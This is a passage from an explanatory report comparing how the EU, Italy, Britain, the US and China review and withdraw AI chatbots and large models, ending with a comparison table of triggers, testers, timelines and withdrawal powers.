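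Under the EU AI Act, makers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring tools, can assess their own compliance. Marsfeldt and colleagues overstate the Act's requirements when they describe review by a notified body as mandatory for high-risk AI in general. The EU has also postponed the deadline for meeting the high-risk requirements, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

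Separate rules cover the largest models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has reached or will reach that level. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice generally send the Commission a report on a new model's risks by the time they release it. They do not have to wait for a reply, although the Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

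Italy has also stopped a chatbot without a law requiring approval before release. Its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy information and an age check. As with Claude Fable 5, officials used a law written for another purpose, but the Italian authority published what OpenAI had to do to restore the service.

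British product safety law does not cover most chatbots because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers write new safety rules, defines a product as a tangible item. Safety rules can therefore apply to a talking toy that contains a chatbot, but not to the same chatbot on a phone. In November 2026 MPs and peers called for the law to cover chatbots, but the definition has not changed.

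Extending British product safety law to chatbots would not by itself create approval before release. The law generally requires companies to sell only safe products and lets authorities order a recall, without inspecting each product first. The change would still be a considerable improvement for parents, because an authority could order a company to withdraw a dangerous companion app. Britain does regulate software with a medical purpose as a medical device, but, as in the United States, a product can avoid review by making no medical claim.

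### How the systems compare

The EU has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. If the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning describes future changes in the first assessment, those changes do not require a second assessment. The FDA times in the table are the agency's goals for standard reviews, and they exclude clinical trials and the days when the agency is waiting for the company.

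| System | Trigger | Tester | Time before release | Updates | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Intended medical use | The maker; the FDA reviews the evidence | 90 days for 510(k), 150 for De Novo | Free within an agreed plan; other significant changes need a new application | The FDA can order recalls and withdraw authorization |
| China's generative AI rules | Public service that could influence opinion | The company or its tester, then officials | No fixed limit; commonly months | The company reassesses important updates | The regulator can suspend the service |
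| EU medical chatbots | Intended medical purpose | A notified body, except in the lowest class | Varies | Significant changes need review | National authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| EU's largest models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer | No waiting period | The developer keeps its risk assessment current | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
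| UK product safety law | Tangible products only | Nobody, for an ordinary chatbot | None | No rule for an ordinary chatbot | None over an ordinary chatbot |
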